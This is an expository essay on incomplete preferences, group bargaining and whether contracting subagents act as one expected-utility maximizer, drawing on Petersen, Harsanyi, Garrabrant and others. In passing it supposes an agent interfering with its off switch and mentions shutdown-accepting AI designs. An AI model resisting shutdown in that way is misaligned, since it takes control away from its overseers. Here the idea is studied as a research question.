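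Petersen starts from Strong Maximality, a rule from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Under this rule, the agent discards every option it likes less than some other option, then anything it finds exactly as good as a discarded option. Suppose someone prefers tea with honey to plain tea and finds plain tea and coffee equally good, but can't compare coffee to tea with honey. She discards the plain tea, and then the coffee because it ties with plain tea.

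Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable if it meets two conditions. Strong Maximality must permit it among the plans still open, and it must not have been worse, from an earlier standpoint, than another plan the agent could have followed. The second condition only narrows down options that the agent has no preference between, so the rule never requires the agent to choose against its current preferences.

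Decision theorists distinguish three ways of carrying out plans, and Petersen treats each separately.

| Type of agent | How it proceeds | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks an acceptable plan, but reconsiders at every step | Takes every sure gain, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated | Predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them | Takes every sure gain, without that proviso |
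| Resolute | Picks a plan at the outset and sticks to it | Takes every sure gain by construction |

A sophisticated agent reasons backwards, so it must predict each of its later choices. If it has gaps in its preferences, there may be no unique choice to predict. It therefore splits the problem into cases, one for each choice it might make, solves each case and compares the solutions. Petersen shows that this procedure can still miss sure gains if the agent uses ordinary Strong Maximality, because that rule compares options at only one point in the tree at a time. Adding the backward look keeps the agent from missing those gains.

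### Whether the gaps survive

An agent might follow this rule for so long, and have to rule out so many options because of its past choices, that it ends up behaving as if it had no gaps in its preferences. This effect is called trammelling. In a section written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows its decision tree, or at least has probabilities for how the tree might unfold. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could equally well have set off for the water, and walking hasn't given it a preference. Petersen presents this as a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

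The argument doesn't cover an agent that has never considered some possibility. Suppose an agent swaps pepperoni for anchovy, believing that trading is over, and then someone offers it mushroom. It has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so it would otherwise be free to choose either. But it gave up pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, so it has to refuse.

For trees without chance events, Petersen proves that such effects are limited. If the surprises bring no new options, the agent remains as free as before to choose among the results that were acceptable at the start. Surprises that bring new options can close some choices, but not others. Suppose the agent's preferences are transitive and its options fall into classes, so that it can compare any two options within a class but none from different classes. Then the choice among the best options of each class always stays open.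 For example, an agent that can rank salaries within Leeds and within Lisbon, but can't compare the two cities, will always be free to choose between the best-paid job in Leeds and the best-paid job in Lisbon.

Committees' preferences rarely divide into classes this neatly. Mushroom and pepperoni form one class and anchovy forms another, so the theorem guarantees that the choice between pepperoni and anchovy stays open. But cheese, which both men rank last, is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, which aren't comparable with each other. Adding cheese therefore breaks the division into classes, and the theorem no longer applies. Petersen's weaker result still does. It guarantees that a choice between unranked options stays open as long as no option is better than any of them. The stronger guarantee suits an agent designed to have such classes, as in some proposals for AI systems that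 accept shutdown.

### Completed at the first step?

In his reply to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen had merely moved all the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow settles on a plan at time zero, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth cares about what the agent does, so it matters little to him that the agent was permitted to do something else.

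Petersen answered that one can't infer an agent's preferences from a single choice. Suppose the agent can have A, A+ or B, and picks B. It doesn't follow that it prefers B to A+, because it might pick A+ next time. It also doesn't follow that it finds B and A+ equally good. If it found them equally good, it would prefer B+ to A+, and would never choose A+ from a menu of A+, B and B+. An agent with gaps in its preferences might choose A+ from that menu, so no complete ranking correctly describes what it may choose from both menus.

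Another reader argued the point further using the upward trades. An agent that has A, and can get A+ only by first trading for B, always trades A for B, although it has no preference between them. So a better option available later can make the agent reliably choose one option over another even when it prefers neither. Petersen agreed that the agent behaves this way but rejected the conclusion, since the agent may still end up with either B or A+.

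After any one run, an observer can find a complete ranking that fits everything the agent did. But the claim that an agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer covers all the choices it might face, and Petersen's two menus show that this claim is false. Wentworth's complaint is strongest when what matters is a single run, such as when an agent decides once whether to interfere with its off switch.

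The commenter who had objected to keeping A tried to show that an agent with gaps would pay to get rid of them. The proposal adds a choice before all the others, in which the agent can complete its preferences or leave them alone. Suppose that without completing them it would trade A for B half the time, and would then go on to A+ half the time. It would finish with A half the time, and with A+ and B a quarter of the time each. Now let it commit to making the first trade always and the second trade three times in four. It would finish with A+ three-quarters of the time and with B a quarter of the time. All the probability of A has moved to A+, so the agent should be willing to pay a small fee for the change. (The commenter's first version had also made B more likely, and so wasn't a pure improvement.)

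A few days later the commenter withdrew the argument. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule never keeps A when it knows that it can get A+, so it has no probability to shift from A to A+ and no reason to pay for such a shift. The commenter now thought that the rule amounts to choosing a best policy at the outset and carrying it out, which protects the agent from money pumps and makes changing its own preferences pointless. The commenter and Thornley still disagreed about whether such an agent can be distinguished from one with complete preferences. The commenter meant that any single sequence of actions could have come from a utility maximizer, while Thornley was thinking of patterns across different choices.

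The withdrawn argument still works when the agent isn't sure it will be able to swap B for A+. In the careers example, with a 1/2 chance of that offer, the agent can keep A, take B and refuse the offer, or take B and accept it. None of these plans is better than another on both weightings, so Thornley's rule lets the agent pick among them at random. But tossing a coin between keeping A and taking B and refusing the offer scores 5 on each weighting, while taking B and accepting A+ scores 5.3 and 5.2. The agent can avoid this loss by including the coin toss among the plans it compares. It doesn't need complete preferences to do this, but it can't always pick at random among acceptable plans.

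More seriously, Thornley concedes that an agent with a gap between X and Y has no reason to resist having it filled. An agent that prefers X to Y has a reason to resist any change that would make it prefer Y, because it would then choose Y. But if an agent with a gap is given a preference for X, it will choose X, which it has no objection to now. Wentworth had already noticed that in all of Thornley's examples the agent is indifferent between keeping its gaps and filling them. So foresight removes the pressure to complete one's preferences but doesn't supply a reason to keep them incomplete, and a slight influence from elsewhere could determine whether the agent completes them.

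### One agent and two pizza-eaters

Petersen stressed that his theorems are about a single agent with gaps in its preferences, not a group of subagents. Wentworth thinks results carry over from one to the other. He suggested that if the subagents would trade with each other until the group's preferences were more complete, a single agent with the same gaps would commit itself to act the same way, though he added that he had never worked through the math. Petersen asked for an example of a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to what Petersen's rule already gave it, and argued that his theorems exclude any such commitment.

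The results for a single agent don't carry over to the group. A single agent that has anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni has no preference between them. A plan made earlier can settle what it does, and it loses nothing by following the plan. But when John and David have anchovy, the group lacks a preference because the two of them have strong and opposite ones. The swap would lower David's utility from 3 to 2 and raise John's from 1 to 3, so David will veto it.

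If John can look ahead, he expects that giving up mushroom, which is worth 2 to him, will leave him with anchovy, which is worth 1, so he vetoes the first trade. He would have vetoed it without foresight too, so looking ahead gives him a better reason for the veto but doesn't get the two men to pepperoni.

Foresight is enough for a group when no member wants to stop halfway. Suppose the second offer is sausage instead of pepperoni. Sausage is worth 4 to each of them, so David will be willing to give up the anchovy, and John can let the first trade through without any promise from David. A short-sighted committee would miss this gain, so Thornley's diagnosis holds for the group in this case too. With pepperoni, David would do better by abandoning the plan partway through, so John needs a contract that binds David to complete it.

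The men would also have to agree on terms. The Caprice Rule allows a single agent to stop at anchovy, but John would never consent to a plan that left David free to stop there. If the contract makes David go on with probability r, John expects 1 + 2r and David expects 3 − r. John does at least as well as with mushroom if r is 1/2 or more, and David does better than with mushroom at any r. Among the values both would accept, David prefers 1/2 and John prefers 1. A single agent doesn't have to bargain over r, and it doesn't need anyone to hold it to the plan once it has the anchovy.

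## Why an efficient group maximizes a weighted sum

Suppose John and David have made an agreement that they will keep. They assign the same probability to each event, and they can let chance decide part of the deal. If their agreement is Pareto efficient, it maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities.

### A line that touches the frontier

Two subagents can choose X, which is worth 10 to the first and 0 to the second, Y, which is worth 7 and 6, or Z, which is worth 0 and 10. Each option is a point on a graph, with the first subagent's utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. A lottery gives each subagent the average of its utilities for the options, weighted by the options' probabilities, so a lottery between two options lies on the straight line between them. A fair coin toss between X and Z lies at (5, 5). All the possible lotteries fill the triangle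 with corners X, Y and Z. The triangle is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

The Pareto frontier consists of the side from X to Y and the side from Y to Z. The coin toss at (5, 5) isn't on it, because both members would rather have Y. Now give the first subagent a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w:

| Option | First subagent | Second subagent | Weighted sum |
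|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Y | 7 | 6 | 6 + w |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

Z has the highest weighted sum when w is below 4/11, Y when w is between 4/11 and 2/3, and X when w is above 2/3. At 4/11, Y and Z tie, along with every lottery between them, and at 2/3 the same is true of X and Y. Every point on the frontier therefore maximizes the sum for some weight.

The same reasoning works for any convex set. If P is an efficient point, the group can't reach any point that both members would prefer to P. Those better points fill the region above and to the right of P. That region and the set of reachable points are both convex, so a straight line through P separates them. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut through the region of better points. All the points on the line have the same weighted sum, for weights that depend on its slope. Since every reachable point is on the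 line or below it, none has a higher sum than P. For groups of more than two, a flat surface called a hyperplane replaces the line, so mathematicians call this the supporting-hyperplane argument.

The argument fails without lotteries. Suppose Y is worth 4 to each member and the group can't randomize. Y is still efficient, because switching to X or Z would hurt one of the members. But its weighted sum is 4 for any weights, while the better of X and Z always scores at least 5. A group that chose Y would therefore be efficient without maximizing any weighted sum. If the group can toss a coin between X and Z, each member's expected value is 5, so Y is no longer efficient.

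An option that maximizes the weighted sum can be inefficient if a weight is zero. Suppose we add an option worth 10 to the first subagent and −1 to the second. If the first subagent has all the weight, this option ties with X, although X is better for the second subagent and no worse for the first. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain that an option that maximizes the sum is sure to be efficient if every weight is positive, but that some efficient options maximize a sum only when a weight is zero. For example, on a frontier shaped like an arc of a circle, the point that gives one subagent the most it can get maximizes the sum only if the other's weight is zero.

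Che and colleagues pick out exactly the efficient points by maximizing in rounds. The group maximizes one weighted sum, then uses another to choose among the options that tie, and continues until a round in which every member has a positive weight. A group that ranked all its options this way could violate the continuity axiom. If the first round gave weight only to the first subagent, no gain to the second would make up for even a tiny loss to the first. But when there are finitely many options and the group can use any lottery over them, one round with all positive weights is always enough, so this complication doesn't affect the pizza example.

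### What the weights add to the pizza contract

When the members agree about probabilities, the weighted sum of their expected utilities equals the expected value of the weighted sum of their utilities. So the weighted sum is a utility function for the group. Ranking gambles and certain outcomes by its expected value satisfies all four axioms.

The pizza contract left open whether anchovy was better than a coin toss between sausage and cheese. If David's weight is w, anchovy scores 1 + 2w and the coin toss scores 2, so the group prefers anchovy when w is above 1/2. The weights also determine how the pizzas rank. Mushroom scores 2 − w and pepperoni scores 3 − w, so anchovy ranks between them, as in the contract, when w is between 1/3 and 2/3.

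The contract in which David gave up his veto with probability 1/3 corresponds to a weight of 2/3 for David. At that weight, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7/3, so the weighted sum is the same whatever the probability, and John and David still have to bargain over what the probability will be.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi derived the same formula from different assumptions in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that every member's preferences satisfy the four axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers any lottery that is better for some members and worse for none,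 the weights can all be positive.

The three options show why. Suppose the group assigns X a utility of 6, Z a utility of 4, and "nothing", which is worth 0 to both members, a utility of 0. These numbers determine Y's utility. An even chance of Y or nothing gives the members 3.5 and 3 on average. A lottery with a 35% chance of X, a 30% chance of Z and a 35% chance of nothing gives them the same averages. Both members are indifferent between these lotteries, so the group must be too. The second lottery is worth 0.35 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3 to the group, and the first is worth half as much as Y. So Y is worth 6.6, which is the weighted sum 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6.

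Harsanyi was writing about ethics. He recounts in his article that economists had stopped treating social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities, and that Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with a function of any form that a person's values might suggest. Harsanyi's theorem greatly narrows the choice of function for anyone who thinks that society's preferences should satisfy the axioms.

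Harsanyi's theorem can't settle whether subagents with contracts will become an expected-utility maximizer, because it assumes the group already is one. The supporting-hyperplane argument assumes only that no member could gain without another losing, but its conclusion is weaker. It shows that some weights fit the group's choice from one set of options, and different weights might fit its choice from another set. Harsanyi's axioms rule this out by requiring the group to have a single ranking of all lotteries.

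### One contract or many

Suppose two subagents face two unrelated problems, and each subagent's utilities from the two add up. In problem 1, the group picks utilities (1, 2) over (10, 0). In problem 2, it picks (2, 1) over (0, 10). Each choice is efficient on its own, because the alternative would make one subagent worse off. But together the two choices give each subagent 3, and the two rejected options would have given each 10.

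| Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Total | Best when the first subagent's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) | never |
| (1, 2) | (0, 10) | (1, 12) | below 2/11 |
| (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) | between 2/11 and 9/11 |
| (10, 0) | (2, 1) | (12, 1) | above 9/11 |

In problem 1, the group gives up 9 units of the first subagent's utility to gain 2 units of the second's. This maximizes a weighted sum only if the first subagent's weight is at most 2/11. In problem 2, the group gives up 9 units of the second subagent's utility to gain 2 units of the first's, which requires the first subagent's weight to be at least 9/11. So each choice maximizes some weighted sum, but no single set of weights fits both.

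The Nash bargaining solution, a sensible-looking rule for dividing gains, can lead to this kind of loss. It maximizes the product of the members' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose they would get 0 without a deal and can use lotteries. In problem 1, the rule gives (1, 2) a probability of 5/9, so the members expect 5 and about 1.1. Problem 2 is the mirror image, so each member expects about 6.1 in total, which is better than 3 but well short of 10. Armstrong (2011), in *In the Pareto-optimised crowd, be sure to know your place*, therefore advises two players who face a series of games to agree on an exchange rate between their utilities and maximize the sum in every game.

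A single contract that covers both problems has the same effect. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a machine that acts for several people, who choose its policy in advance. The policy covers every sequence of observations the machine might make, and the people can also choose among policies at random. Each policy gives each person an expected utility, so the supporting-hyperplane argument applies to whole policies as it does to pizzas. An efficient policy therefore maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities across everything that might happen.

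If the people share the same beliefs, the same weights apply at every step. Otherwise, in some situation with a nonzero chance of arising, the machine's action would give a lower weighted sum than another available option. Changing what it does there would raise the total, so the original policy couldn't have been the best one for those weights. If the people's beliefs differ, an efficient policy may shift the weights as evidence comes in. Critch and Russell credit the shared-belief result to Harsanyi, although the result assumes efficiency, whereas Harsanyi assumed that the group satisfies the axioms. They also state that every maximizer is efficient, which needs the qualification about zero weights.

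The same problem arises when different members make separate deals. Armstrong considers three players who pair off for three independent games. Suppose each pair maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Players 1 and 2 give player 2's utility twice the weight of player 1's, players 2 and 3 give player 3's twice the weight of player 2's, and players 3 and 1 give player 1's twice the weight of player 3's. If the frontiers are smooth, player 2 can give up 0.1 in the first game and player 1 will gain almost 0.2. Player 3 can do the same for player 2 in the second game, and player 1 can do the same for player 3 in the third. Each player then loses 0.1 in one game and gains almost 0.2 in another.

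No pair could have found this improvement alone, because in each game one of the two players loses. Armstrong compares the weights to exchange rates between pounds, dollars and euros. The rates are consistent if converting money around the circle returns the amount you started with, and in that case the three deals are efficient together. If the frontiers are smooth and the rates are inconsistent, some change to the deals would benefit everyone. At a corner such as Y, the deals may be efficient even if the stated rates are inconsistent, but then some consistent set of rates would have led to the same choices. The result extends to a circle of any number of players.

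A group with many separate contracts may look like an expected-utility maximizer within each one and still miss large gains overall. To act as one maximizer, its members need one contract that covers all their problems, or they must at least use the same weights in every contract.

### Where the weights come from

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how the players were supposed to agree on the exchange rate. Efficiency doesn't help them choose one, because X, Y and Z are all efficient. They can't simply agree on equal weights either, because utilities have no common unit. With the numbers given, Y has the highest total under equal weights. Multiplying all the second subagent's utilities by 10 would describe the same preferences, but Z would then have the highest total, at 100 to Y's 67.

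The weights needn't be fair. Another commenter on Armstrong's post describes three players who divide a jackpot by majority vote. They can split it three ways, which increases it by 5%, or two of them can split it and leave the third with nothing. The two-way split is efficient, and it maximizes a weighted sum if the winners have weights of 49 each and the loser has a weight of 2. The winners have larger weights because two votes are enough to win.

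Soares relies on a shared idea of a fair split, and suggests that two people dividing a sum of money should each get a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. This rule doesn't depend on the units of utility. With X, Y and Z, however, halfway is 5 each, and both subagents would prefer Y. They could instead choose the efficient lottery that gives each the same fraction of their maximum, which is Y with probability 10/11 and Z with probability 1/11, for about 6.4 each. The Nash bargaining solution is Y for certain. The first subagent does better under Nash and the second does better under the equal-fraction rule, so they could agree to be fair and still disagree about which rule to use.

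Another approach is to set a common scale by convention. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato, 2007) examines a rule that rescales each member's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds them up. X scores 1, Y scores 1.3 and Z scores 1, so the group picks Y. But if someone adds an option worth 0 to the first subagent and 30 to the second, the second subagent's scale stretches to 30, and Y's score falls to 0.9 while X's remains 1. The group now ranks X above Y, though neither option has changed. If the group recalculates the scale for every problem, it is back to making separate deals with different weights, so it has to fix the scale once, for everything it might ever face.

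Weights may also reflect power. *Gains from trade* proposes a rule that gives a party less weight the larger its maximum possible gain from the other party. In its example, an alien that owns a leaf bargains with a republic that has the resources of a galaxy. The alien could gain enormously if all those resources were used to make leaves, so the rule divides the alien's utility by a huge number, and the republic gets nearly everything it wants.

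If the members can pay each other, money may supply the missing unit. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide some tokens. Two standard bargaining rules would give tokens to each of them, but both can do better if Bob takes all the tokens and Alice gets a share of the money. Suppose the utilities in X, Y and Z are in dollars, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to each member. Y is then worth $13 in total, while X and Z are worth $10 each. Even if the first subagent could insist on X, the second could offer it $3.50 to switch to Y. They would then have $10.50 and $2.50 instead of $10 and nothing. So the group picks Y regardless of which member has more bargaining power, and the members bargain only over the payment.

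### The representative agent

A similar result holds for markets. In 1960, Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive market without frictions reaches an outcome that maximizes a weighted sum of the traders' utilities. A trader's weight is large when an extra dollar adds little to her utility, so wealthy traders tend to have large weights. In 1982, George Constantinides extended this to trade over time and under uncertainty. If traders share beliefs and markets are complete, meaning they can trade claims on every possible event, prices are the same as if a representative agent with a weighted-sum utility function owned everything.

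Nobody in the market has to report a utility function or calculate the weighted sum. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a computer science PhD student, makes this point against critics who say subagents would lie about their utilities. In his view, the weighted sum describes the outcome, and finding a mechanism that produces that outcome is a separate problem.

In Alice and Bob's pepper market, with their utility functions, each trader's weight equals his or her share of the wealth. If Alice owns a fraction a of the wealth, the representative agent's utility from the market's total stock, leaving out a constant, is (1 + a)/2 × log(peppers) + (2 − a)/2 × log(mushrooms). Wentworth had denied that any one utility function predicts whether this market will take 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms. Suppose again that the market has 20 mushrooms and the price is three peppers to a mushroom. The representative agent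 accepts the offer if Alice owns more than half the wealth, refuses it if she owns less, and is indifferent if she owns exactly half.

Without contracts, these weights change over time. Suppose the outside price of a mushroom is three peppers. Alice has 40 peppers and 6⅔ mushrooms, and Bob has 20 peppers and 13⅓ mushrooms, so each has wealth worth 60 peppers and a weight of 1/2. If the price doubles, Alice's goods are worth 80 peppers and Bob's are worth 100, so Alice's weight falls to 4/9. If the price halves instead, her goods are worth 50 peppers and Bob's are worth 40, so her weight rises to 5/9. As Wentworth observed, the market's response to the same offers then depends on its history.

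A contract can prevent this. Bob promises to pay Alice 10 peppers if the price doubles, and Alice promises to pay Bob 5 if it halves. They remain equally rich either way, and their weights stay at 1/2. If the two price changes are equally likely, both are slightly better off with this insurance. This supports Wentworth and Lorell's claim that a market whose traders can write every useful contract has a representative agent.

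But the contract keeps whatever weights the traders started with. If Alice had been twice as rich as Bob when they signed, the market would have had a different utility function. In 1953, W. M. Gorman showed that the distribution of wealth makes no difference to a market's demand only if, roughly, every trader would spend an extra dollar the same way. Alice would spend two-thirds of it on peppers and Bob one-third, so they fail this condition, as traders with different tastes usually do. To predict the market's choices, you would need to know what Alice and Bob each owned when they signed, as well as what they wanted.

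## Coin tosses, fairness and the independence axiom

Weights usually determine which point on the frontier a group chooses, but they can fail to when the frontier is a straight line. Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake, and each one's utility is the fraction they get. The frontier is then a straight line from (1, 0), where Alice gets everything, to (0, 1), where Bob does. If Alice's weight is above 1/2, the weighted sum is highest when she gets the whole cake. If it is below 1/2, the sum is highest when Bob does. At exactly 1/2, every division gives the same sum, so the group is indifferent between them.

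Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, used this case in 2025 to argue that a single expected-utility maximizer is a poor model of what a group becomes. Bob would reject the first arrangement and Alice the second. Under the third, the slightest outside incentive could move the whole cake from one of them to the other. But both might agree to cut the cake in half or toss a coin for it, since either would give each of them an expected 1/2.

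The group could adopt a utility function that favors equal shares, such as the product of Alice's and Bob's fractions of a cake. This is 1/4 if each gets half and 0 if one gets everything. The group would then maximize expected utility, but it would sometimes overrule its members. Suppose they can either have half a cake each or toss a coin for a cake that is 10% larger. Alice and Bob both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 0.55 of the original cake. The group prefers the halves, because the product is 0 whichever way the coin lands. To follow its members' preferences whenever they agree, the group must value a toss for the original cake exactly as much as the two halves. If it prefers the halves to giving either person everything, it must also prefer the toss to giving either person everything.

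### Why a toss can't be better than both prizes

An expected-utility maximizer can't have that last preference, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its prizes, and an average is never higher than the highest number in it.

The independence axiom gives the same result without using utility. Suppose the group likes "Alice gets the cake" at least as much as "Bob gets the cake". Mixing each option 50-50 with "Alice gets the cake" leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into the coin toss. By independence, the group must then like giving Alice the cake at least as much as tossing for it. If the group ranks Bob's outcome higher, the same argument works with the names swapped. A group that strictly prefers the toss to both outcomes therefore violates independence.

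This is different from a taste for gambling. An agent whose utility is the square of its money prefers a toss between $0 and $2 to a sure $1, because the toss has an expected utility of 2 and the sure $1 has a utility of 1. It still prefers a sure $2 to the toss.

Choosing the toss doesn't violate the axiom either, as long as the toss uses up none of the cake. With equal weights, the group is indifferent, so it may as well use a coin. But suppose nobody can cut the cake, and arranging a toss that both trust uses up 1% of it. Alice and Bob then expect 0.495 each, and they may both sign a contract to toss, since neither will let the other have the cake outright. If the weights add up to 1, giving the cake to the person with the larger weight scores at least 0.5 and the toss scores only 0.495, so no weighted sum selects the toss they agreed on.

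### The kidney and the treat

Diamond (1967) gave the best-known argument that a group should value the toss in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article of almost the same name. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, illustrate it with a case in which a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin, because the patient who loses will at least have had a chance.

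But however the coin lands, one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, and neither result is better than the other. A planner who looks only at these results must find the toss exactly as good as giving the kidney to the first patient. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's preferences satisfy the four axioms, so anyone who thinks the toss is better has to reject that assumption or describe the results differently.

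Bradley and Stefánsson show that tossing a coin can be worse than choosing the recipient outright, even for a planner who dislikes inequality. Suppose $100 can go to Ann or to Bob, and the planner thinks that giving it all to one of them is only as good as giving each $40. If an even chance of the $100 is worth $50 to each, the toss is better than choosing outright. If they dislike risk so much that the chance is worth only $30 to each, the toss is worse. If the two have the same attitude to risk and the planner respects their shared preferences, the toss is better exactly when the planner is more averse to inequality than they are to risk.

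Eyal argues in *Against Fair Chances* that fairness doesn't apply directly to prospects and risks, and that equalizing them has no value of its own. On this view, a hospital that paid to toss a coin would need a reason other than equalizing chances, such as avoiding favoritism.

The economist Mark Machina added a second stage to the puzzle in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers another toss to giving his sister the treat. If the mother agrees to toss again, she will have the same reason to do so after every result, and if each toss costs a little money, she will keep paying. In Machina's example, the mother refuses because her son has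 already had his chance.

The son's argument assumes that the best choice now depends only on what can still happen, an assumption decision theorists call consequentialism. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's objection that consequentialism is a version over time of the separability that people who reject expected utility deny. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, add that a second toss would spoil the fairness of the first. If the mother tosses again only when her daughter wins, her son's overall chance of winning is 3/4 and her daughter's is 1/4.

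They also consider a case in which the planner has a reason to abandon the toss. The planner can give a good to one person, or accept a small loss and toss a coin between two others. Once the coin has landed, the chances are in the past, and giving the good to the first person would avoid the loss. A planner who expected to follow this reasoning would see no point in tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that having had a chance is a lasting benefit, which the planner would destroy by ignoring the coin. This seems right, at least in that nobody has a real chance if the planner won't follow the coin. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by contrast, defends independence and includes a chapter against agents who stick to a plan simply because they made it. Subagents with a binding contract need such resolve less, because the contract holds them to the result.

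### The couple who might move to California

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, rejects independence because he thinks a group may want to be fair across possible futures. His example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston over Atlanta. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. They decide to go to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come, because the plan as a whole already favors Bob so much.

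Garrabrant would have a group maximize a geometric mean of its members' expected utilities. For two members who count equally, this means maximizing the product of their expected utilities. Suppose Alice values Atlanta at 3 and Boston and California at 2 each, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 5 and California at 20.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
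| Boston | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 16.2 | 35.64 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 17 | 34 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but reverses this when each is mixed with the same 80% chance of California. That violates independence.

Someone could try to exploit them by waiting until the offer fell through and then charging a penny to switch the plan from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, since they are still following the plan they chose before they knew the outcome. A critic objected that Bob would still be happier in Boston, and that both could do better if he promised to compensate Alice for moving there. Garrabrant agrees that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities. He chose the example of where to spend their lives because compensating someone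 for so large a decision may be impossible.

If the couple moves to Atlanta instead of Boston, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 4, so the weighted sum rises only if Alice's weight is above 0.8. The prospect of California shrinks both numbers by the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 0.8. Yet the couple acts as if Alice's weight were at most 0.8 without that prospect and at least 0.8 with it. This is the same problem as making separate deals with different weights, except that here the deals belong to different possible worlds.

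After they sign, however, they behave exactly like a maximizer who gives Alice a fixed weight of, say, 0.85. They go to California if they can and to Atlanta if they can't, and they refuse to switch to Boston. An observer could find the violation only by comparing them with a couple who never had a chance of going to California. So Garrabrant's example undermines the idea that a group has the same utility function regardless of the circumstances in which its members bargained, but it does much less to undermine the idea that a group acts as a maximizer once it has signed one comprehensive contract.

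### Can the cake be shared by one maximizer?

Readers of Ngo's argument suggested that Alice and Bob could toss a coin once and then have the group maximize only the winner's utility. If they had agreed on an uneven split, such as 0.7 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, they could use a biased coin. Ngo answered that a random choice between two weighted sums isn't a weighted sum, and that the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

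The first of these answers is weaker than it looks, because with equal weights every division of the cake ties, so tossing a coin and obeying it also maximizes the weighted sum. The group needs a rule for breaking ties, but it doesn't need to violate any axiom unless it has to give something up to toss the coin. Even then, it gives something up only once. After the toss, the group is an ordinary maximizer with all its weight on one member, which the members may dislike if they wanted both their interests to count in later decisions.

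A different reply is that Alice and Bob would often do better than a coin toss if their utilities are linear. Suppose the same ingredients will make either 12 cakes for one of them or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who would get 12. If they toss a coin for the ingredients, each expects 5.5 cakes. If they give all the ingredients to whoever turns out to be the one who would get 12, each expects 6. A maximizer that gives their utilities equal weight would choose this second plan, which doesn't require a coin toss.

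This works because Alice and Bob don't yet know which of them could be given more cakes. If they already know it is Bob, equal weights give him everything and Alice won't sign, so they are back to bargaining over a straight line of possible splits, from 10 cakes for her to 12 for him. Ngo accepted the reply for ideal bargainers, but thought it would fail if the bargaining were even slightly less ideal.

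The problem also fades if each extra slice is worth less than the last. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their share. The frontier is then a quarter circle, and equal weights give each person half the cake. Both prefer this to a coin toss for the whole cake, because half is worth about 0.71 to each of them and the toss only 0.5. Small changes in the weights now lead to moderate changes in the division. If Alice's weight rises to 0.6, for example, her share rises to about 69%, not 100%.

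Diminishing returns don't help when the members want something indivisible, like the kidney, or when a partial share is useless. Wei Dai gave an example of the second kind in which one AI wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips and another wants at least 60% made into staples. Any smaller share, including half, is worthless to them. Suppose a merged AI would succeed with probability 0.95 if it tried to make paperclips and 0.94 if it tried to make staples. With equal weights, it would always make paperclips, so the AI that wants staples would have no reason to merge. A coin toss would give them chances of 0.475 and 0.47, which both might prefer to a war.

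### Is "won a fair toss" a separate outcome?

Defenders of independence, including the philosopher John Broome, have also replied to Diamond that if a fair procedure matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. "Alice wins the cake in a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "someone simply gives Alice the cake".

Suppose Alice and Bob each value having had a fair chance at 0.1, win or lose. The winner of a toss gets 1.1 and the loser gets 0.1, so each expects 0.6. With equal weights, the toss scores 0.6 and giving the cake to either person without a toss scores 0.5. The group can therefore give something up for a toss without violating independence, because the toss is no better than its own prizes. Each prize also scores 0.6 when its description includes the fair chance. The group prefers the toss whenever Alice's weight is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the weights don't have to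 be equal.

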